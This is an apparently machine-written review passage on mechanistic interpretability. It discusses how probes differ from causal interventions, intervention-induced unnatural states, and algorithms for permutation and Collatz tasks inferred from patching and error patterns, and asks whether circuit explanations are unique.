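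In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers to close nested brackets. Probes could read how deeply each bracket was nested, but removing that information from the hidden states hardly affected accuracy, which suggested that the network didn't need it. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, while blocking a random connection lowered it by only 0.014. But when they intervened on the query and key vectors, they found that the readable directions did help determine where attention went.

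A network can also use information that probes read only weakly. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) patched a vision transformer that counts objects in images. In the middle layers, probes could read the total count only weakly from the objects' positions, but patching those positions could change the network's answer. In the final layers, probes read the count there with over 90% accuracy, but patching no longer had any effect, probably because the information had already reached the position that produces the answer. Given the middle-layer result, a weak probe result at an output position in Darade and Thorat's network would not rule out a quotient there.

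Language models do not always show such a mismatch in arithmetic either. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) builds on Levy and Geva's finding that these models represent numbers digit by digit. It identifies separate circuits for different digit positions and uses interventions to confirm that they contribute to the answer.

### Do interventions put the network in unnatural states?

These methods may create internal states that never occur on real inputs, in which case the network's response might reveal little about how it normally works. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common methods move hidden states away from their usual distribution. The change can be harmless if it does not affect later layers. But they also showed, in a small constructed network, that an intervention could produce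 the expected answer by switching on a unit that is inactive for every natural input.

It is hard to say how often this happens. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models so that they would know which interventions relied on those pathways. They also checked how many successful interventions in the original models depended on units outside their normal range. The share was at most 0.8% in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, but about 30% in Qwen2.5-7B for one method on a grammar task, where the method had to avoid the directions most likely to carry the real signal. These checks can miss unusual combinations of units that are each within their normal range, so the true rates may be higher.

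The objection applies most clearly to Darade and Thorat's ablations. A network that never ignores D in normal use may behave erratically when forced to, so the fall to 64.46% may not measure how much information the early layers carry. The objection is even stronger for the circuit search, because its final test blocks many connections at once. Blocking random connections, as Sharma and colleagues did, would help separate the loss of specific information from general disruption. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) used a similar check for interventions on hidden states. The interventions moved the states by similar amounts at two neighbouring positions but had very different effects on the answer, so the size of the disturbance could not explain the difference.

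The objection is weaker against the patching results. When the donor differs only in D, the patched run closely matches a real one. When the donor differs in N or B, the output receives an unnatural mixture, such as quotient information for 165 alongside the digits of 173, but this mixture never changed the answer to the donor's. For the objection to hold, the network would have to use the quotient from the position of D normally and stop using it whenever it conflicted with N. This is possible, but it seems much less likely than the simpler explanation that the output doesn't use the quotient from that position at all.

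### Results for binary digits

Darade and Thorat do not report separate results for B = 2 or any other base, and their pooled probe scores provide almost no information about bits. Over all valid prompts, an R² of 0.94 for the answer corresponds to a typical error of about 1.4. A probe that always predicted 0.5 on binary prompts could not distinguish a 0 from a 1, but it would be off by only 0.5 on those prompts, which would lower the pooled R² by less than 0.001.

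The paper also does not list which five bases each test set contains. If the choice was random, B = 2 had about a 17% chance of being in any one test set and a 43% chance of being in at least one of the three. If a test set included B = 2, the network must have been more than 98% accurate on that base. Binary numbers have more digits than numbers in other bases, so they would make up around 30% or more of that test set, and an error rate of 2% or more on them would have pulled the average below 99.83%.

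Donors that differed in N or B never changed the answer, so the patching results would also apply to any binary prompts in the test sets. Otherwise, the evidence for B = 2 is indirect. Darade and Thorat trained one network on all bases, which favors similar methods across bases, but the network could have learned a separate method for binary, which has the most digit positions and only two possible answers. To check, researchers could rerun the patching on binary prompts alone and replace the regression for the answer with a yes-or-no probe for each bit.

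## Evidence that separates one algorithm from another: permutation tracking and error patterns

Darade and Thorat's patching experiments ruled out one way of computing the answer but did not identify the algorithm their networks used. Researchers can learn more by writing down several complete algorithms in advance and testing the network in cases where their predictions differ. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, did this for models that track the order of objects through a long series of rearrangements.

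### Tracking three objects

A *permutation* is a rearrangement, such as swapping the first two objects or moving the first one to the end. The models read a sequence of permutations, one per token, and output the current order after each one. A permutation is odd if it takes an odd number of swaps and even otherwise. Moving the first of three objects to the end takes two swaps, so it is even.

| Permutation | Its parity | New order | Parity of the order |
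|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | ABC | even |
| Swap the first two | odd | BAC | odd |
| Move the first to the end | even | ACB | odd |
| Swap the last two | odd | ABC | even |

Three of the six possible orders (ABC, BCA and CAB) are an even number of swaps from the starting order, and the other three (ACB, BAC and CBA) are an odd number away.

The parity of the current order is the number of odd permutations so far, modulo 2. Each token determines the parity of its own permutation, so the task is equivalent to computing the parity of a bit string with a 1 for each odd permutation. The answer depends on every token, unlike the parity of an integer written in base 8, which depends only on the last digit. If all permutations are equally likely, a linear probe on the raw tokens does no better than chance for sequences of two or more permutations.

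### Four candidate algorithms

Li and colleagues mostly fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a language model with 12 layers, on sequences of 100 permutations of three or five objects. They considered four algorithms:

- **Sequential.** The model applies one permutation per layer, from left to right. With 12 layers, it could track only about the first dozen steps.
- **Parallel.** The model finds the order in a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence. For three objects, it can keep the parity and count rotations modulo 3. The direction of the count depends on the parity so far, as in a recurrent network sketched in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026).
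- **Associative.** The model combines neighbouring permutations, then neighbouring pairs, and so on. This works because a₀a₁a₂a₃ = (a₀a₁)(a₂a₃). After layer l, each position holds the combined effect of the last 2^l permutations, so seven layers are enough for 100.
- **Parity-associative.** The model computes the parity in a few early layers and works out the rest by combining neighbours.

If the network uses the associative algorithm, the share of the 100 positions where a probe can read the order should double with each layer, from 2% after layer 1 to 64% after layer 6. If it uses the sequential algorithm, that share should grow by only about one percentage point per layer. If it uses the parity-associative algorithm, the share should double as in the associative case, but a probe should be able to read parity at every position from an early layer.

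For the patching test, Li and colleagues replaced the first permutation in a sequence, which changed the correct answer. They then restored the original hidden states at one layer, for every position up to a chosen point, and checked whether the original answer returned. If an associative model reads eight permutations, the second position holds the combined effect of the first two after layer 1. The fourth position holds the combined effect of the first four after layer 2, and the eighth holds that of all eight after layer 3. To recover the original answer, the restored stretch therefore has to reach position 2 after layer 1, position 4 after layer 2, and position 8 after layer 3.

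A parity-associative model should behave the same way if the replacement and original permutations have the same parity. If their parities differ, restoring earlier positions should stop helping once the model has computed the parity at the last position. The answer should then have the wrong parity, even though the model can still recover other information about the order.

### What the models did

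Some models matched the predictions of the associative algorithm and others matched those of the parity-associative algorithm, sometimes even when the models differed only in the order of their training data. Li and colleagues found no evidence for the sequential or parallel algorithms.

In parity-associative models tracking three objects, probes for the objects' order assigned the correct order a probability of about 1/3 from roughly the second layer, on sequences too long for that layer to resolve fully. Knowing only the parity would give the same probability, because it narrows six equally likely orders to three equally likely ones. With five objects, parity would leave 60 of the 120 orders, so the probability would be 1/60.

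In some associative models, a linear probe could not read parity at any layer, although another probe could read the order in the later layers. In other associative models, the parity probe succeeded only at the last layer. Training a transformer on this task therefore does not always make parity readable, and a failed parity probe does not mean the model has lost track of the order.

The patching results separate the two groups in the same way. When the replacement permutation had the same parity as the original, both types of model showed the doubling pattern. When the parities differed, the associative models still showed this pattern, but the parity-associative models computed parity at around layers 3 to 5. Restoring earlier positions after those layers produced answers with the wrong parity.

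This result shows that the answer depends on parity that the model computes separately from the rest of the order, which the probes could not show. The intervention is also unlikely to have simply disrupted the network, because general damage probably would not produce errors with the wrong parity so consistently.

Several other measurements agree with this division:

| | Associative | Parity-associative |
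|---|---|---|
| Highest parity-head score, three objects | 3% | 90% |
| Sequence length at which accuracy falls below 98% | Same for parity and order | Longer for parity |
| Course of training | Parity and order improve together | Parity first, then order |

The parity-head score is the share of sequence lengths at which an attention head attends significantly more to odd permutations than to even ones. Such a head would be useful for counting odd permutations.

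Li and colleagues could also influence which algorithm a model learned by training it on parity first. Pretrained Pythia models usually became associative, but with this extra step they consistently became parity-associative. Learning parity early was not an advantage here, since the associative models generally handled longer sequences better. They stress that their predictions are necessary but not sufficient conditions for each algorithm, and that the real mechanisms are probably more complicated.

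### Identifying parity from partial accuracy

The 1/3 probability can also appear in a model's answers, even without a probe. In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) trained small transformers on permutations and other sets of operations. The models tracked short sequences exactly. On longer ones, their answers usually fell in the right class of states but were close to random guesses within it. If a class contains f states, about one in f of those answers should be correct.

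| What the model tracks | Number of states | States per class | Expected accuracy within the class | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All orders of three objects | 6 | 3 | 33.3% | 33.3–33.4% |
| Even permutations of four objects | 12 | 4 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| All orders of four objects | 24 | 12 | 8.3% | 8.3–8.4% |

In the first and last rows, the classes are the even and odd orders. In the middle row, the models tracked a different property, which divides the twelve orders into three classes. Parity cannot explain that result because all twelve orders are even.

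A model can determine all of these classes without knowing the order of the inputs. Zhang and Li shuffled the earlier permutations and found that predictions beyond the exactly tracked length hardly changed. They prove that, for three objects and sequences of at least three permutations, parity is the only information about the final order that a model can always recover from the shuffled inputs. This may explain why parity is often easier to learn than the full order, but it doesn't explain why learning often stops there. One model trained on four objects still tracked only about nine steps exactly after five million updates.

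Recurrent networks could learn other classes. One network grouped the 60 even permutations of five objects into 20 classes of three and stored the class in a three-dimensional part of its hidden state. When Zhang and Li replaced that part with values from another sequence, the network's later predictions followed the other sequence's class, which is direct evidence that the network used these classes.

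### Loop lengths in the long Collatz step

Charton and Narayanan also inferred classes from their models' answers, but the classes were residues modulo powers of two. Their long Collatz step starts with an odd number n and replaces it with (3n + 1)/2 until the result is even. It then halves that number until the result is odd again. If the first loop runs k times and the second k′ times, the answer is

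((3/2)^k · (n + 1) − 1) / 2^k′

| n | Binary | k | After the first loop | k′ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 177 | 10110001 | 1 | 266 | 1 | 133 |
| 171 | 10101011 | 2 | 386 | 1 | 193 |
| 173 | 10101101 | 1 | 260 | 2 | 65 |
| 175 | 10101111 | 4 | 890 | 1 | 445 |

k is the number of 1s at the right-hand end of n in binary, so n = 2^k·m − 1 for some odd m. One pass through the first loop turns this into 2^(k−1)·3m − 1, which ends in one fewer 1. After k passes, the result is even.

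The bits further left determine k′. For example, if k = 1, then n = 4m + 1. The first loop gives 6m + 2, and halving it gives 3m + 1. If m is even, n ends in 001, and the second loop stops because 3m + 1 is odd. If m is odd, the second loop continues, and the next bit of n determines whether the following result is odd. In general, the last k + k′ + 1 bits of n fix both loop lengths, and each pair (k, k′) applies to one in 2^(k+k′) odd numbers.

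A model's accuracy should therefore depend on which pairs it has learned:

| Pairs (k, k′) learned | Expected accuracy | Measured in odd bases |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 25% | 24.8% in base 3 |
| Also (2, 1) | 37.5% | 37.3% in base 11 |
| Also (1, 2) and (3, 1) | 56.3% | 55.4–56.9% in eight bases, including 5 and 13 |
| Also (1, 3), (2, 2) and (4, 1) | 71.9% | 70.2–71.7% in eleven bases, including 7 and 21 |

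Models generally did better in even bases. They reached 99.7% in bases 16, 24 and 32, and between 95% and 99% in bases 2 and 10. Models in all bases learned the classes in the same order, starting with the shortest loops.

In every odd base except 3 and 11, roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of the wrong answers were exactly the correct answer multiplied by a power of two, as if the model had stopped halving too early. For inputs with k = 1, the base-27 model could handle up to three halvings. When an input needed more, the model almost always gave the result after three. For 181, the first loop gives 272, which takes four halvings to reach 17, so this pattern predicts an answer of 34. When the first loop was longer than any a model had learned, the model usually answered as if k were the largest value it had learned and k′ were 1.

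These errors are evidence about the algorithm even without a probe. In the one-step Collatz experiments, a probe could read residues whether or not the network had learned to use them, but in the long-step experiments, the accuracy of the answers depends on the residue. The base-11 model, for example, was at least 96.6% accurate on inputs that leave a remainder of 1, 9 or 11 modulo 16, and less than 1% accurate on every other odd residue. The test numbers went up to a trillion and almost none had appeared in training, so the model can't have memorised them and must have used information closely related to n mod 16.

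The pattern depends on the training data. Short loops are also the most common, so Charton and Narayanan retrained the models with more examples of long first loops. The odd-base models then reached a maximum accuracy of only 1.3%. The usual mix of examples seems to help them learn the classes one at a time.

The errors don't determine how the models represent these classes internally. A model might compute each low-order bit, store k and k′ directly, or calculate answers for several loop lengths and choose between them. All of these methods could produce the same errors. Charton and Narayanan did not examine hidden states, and they call it a mystery how odd-base models obtain the binary information.

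Charton and Narayanan tested whether the models might first convert n to binary. They trained separate models to convert numbers between bases, and nearly all failed unless one base was a multiple of the other. This makes full conversion unlikely, but finding only the last four bits is easier, so a model might still compute n mod 16. They also trained models to output only the loop lengths, k and k′. These models were always right in bases 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, where the input digits contain the binary ending, and almost always right in bases 24 and 48. In most other bases they did worse than the models trained on the full step. In odd bases they always answered (1, 1), which is correct 25% of the time. Charton and Narayanan suspect that training gets stuck on this answer because it often gets at least one of the two numbers right. A network can therefore learn to distinguish loop lengths as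 part of a larger calculation but fail when they are the only target.

To find out what the long-step models store, researchers could probe for the bits and the loop lengths separately. They could then patch hidden states between inputs that differ in only one of these properties.

### Can several algorithms fit the same evidence?

Even a successful patching experiment may not identify a unique algorithm. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, the parity of two bits. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in several ways, such as "at least one, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

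"Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?" reports 85 parts of a network that each computed XOR perfectly by themselves. On average, each part had 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates. The paper also tests two algorithms by looking for neurons that match their intermediate gates. Neurons counted as a match only if patching them changed the output exactly as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with 159 different assignments of gates to neurons in total.

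Some of this disagreement is about location, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two sets of neurons as two incompatible explanations. A more serious problem is that two different algorithms also passed the same causal test. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five increased the median number of perfect assignments from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, so networks with less spare capacity may be less ambiguous. Even so, the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 working circuits.

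The problem gets worse if researchers allow any mapping between an algorithm and the hidden states. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, for any algorithm and any network, some mapping aligns the two perfectly. In its experiments, even randomly initialised networks achieved near-perfect scores. The paper suggests allowing only linear mappings when there is reason to think the network represents the relevant features linearly. This is an argument for keeping parity probes linear, but this restriction would exclude algorithms that use a nonlinear code. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks that store sequences in such a code.

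Another response is to prefer the simplest explanation that works. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) discusses criteria for circuits, including whether they reproduce the behaviour, include everything important and contain nothing unnecessary. These criteria can rule out poor explanations, but Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which the two simplest explanations are symmetrical, so simplicity gives no reason to choose one over the other.

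*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) questions whether researchers should expect a unique explanation, and argues for judging explanations by how well they support prediction, intervention and causal understanding. This seems reasonable when explanations differ only in wording or level of detail, but it is less convincing when they predict different behaviour. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared circuits found through different defensible analysis choices and concluded that they were not functionally interchangeable.

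*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting every explanation that fits, then looking for interventions that would distinguish between them. For the parity-associative models, all of these explanations would probably have the model computing parity early and combining it with other information later. It is hard to see how else restoring the earlier positions could leave the answer with the wrong parity.

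The other information is less certain, but some of the uncertainty is harmless. In models of three objects, Li and colleagues found that the hidden states grouped the six orders into three pairs, each with one even and one odd order. One possible pairing is ABC with BAC, BCA with ACB, and CAB with CBA. They suggest that a model with these pairs may represent each order as an optional swap of the first two objects followed by zero, one or two rotations. The model could equally be tracking the position of C, which is the same in both orders of each pair. The number of rotations determines C's position and vice versa, so researchers do not need to choose between the two descriptions.

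It matters more whether a model uses one procedure for all sequence lengths or learns a separate one for each, because a single procedure is more likely to work on new lengths. On a similar task with five objects, *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) found that transformers seem to learn largely separate solutions for each length. If the models Li and colleagues studied do the same, "associative" may describe a family of related solutions rather than a single algorithm.
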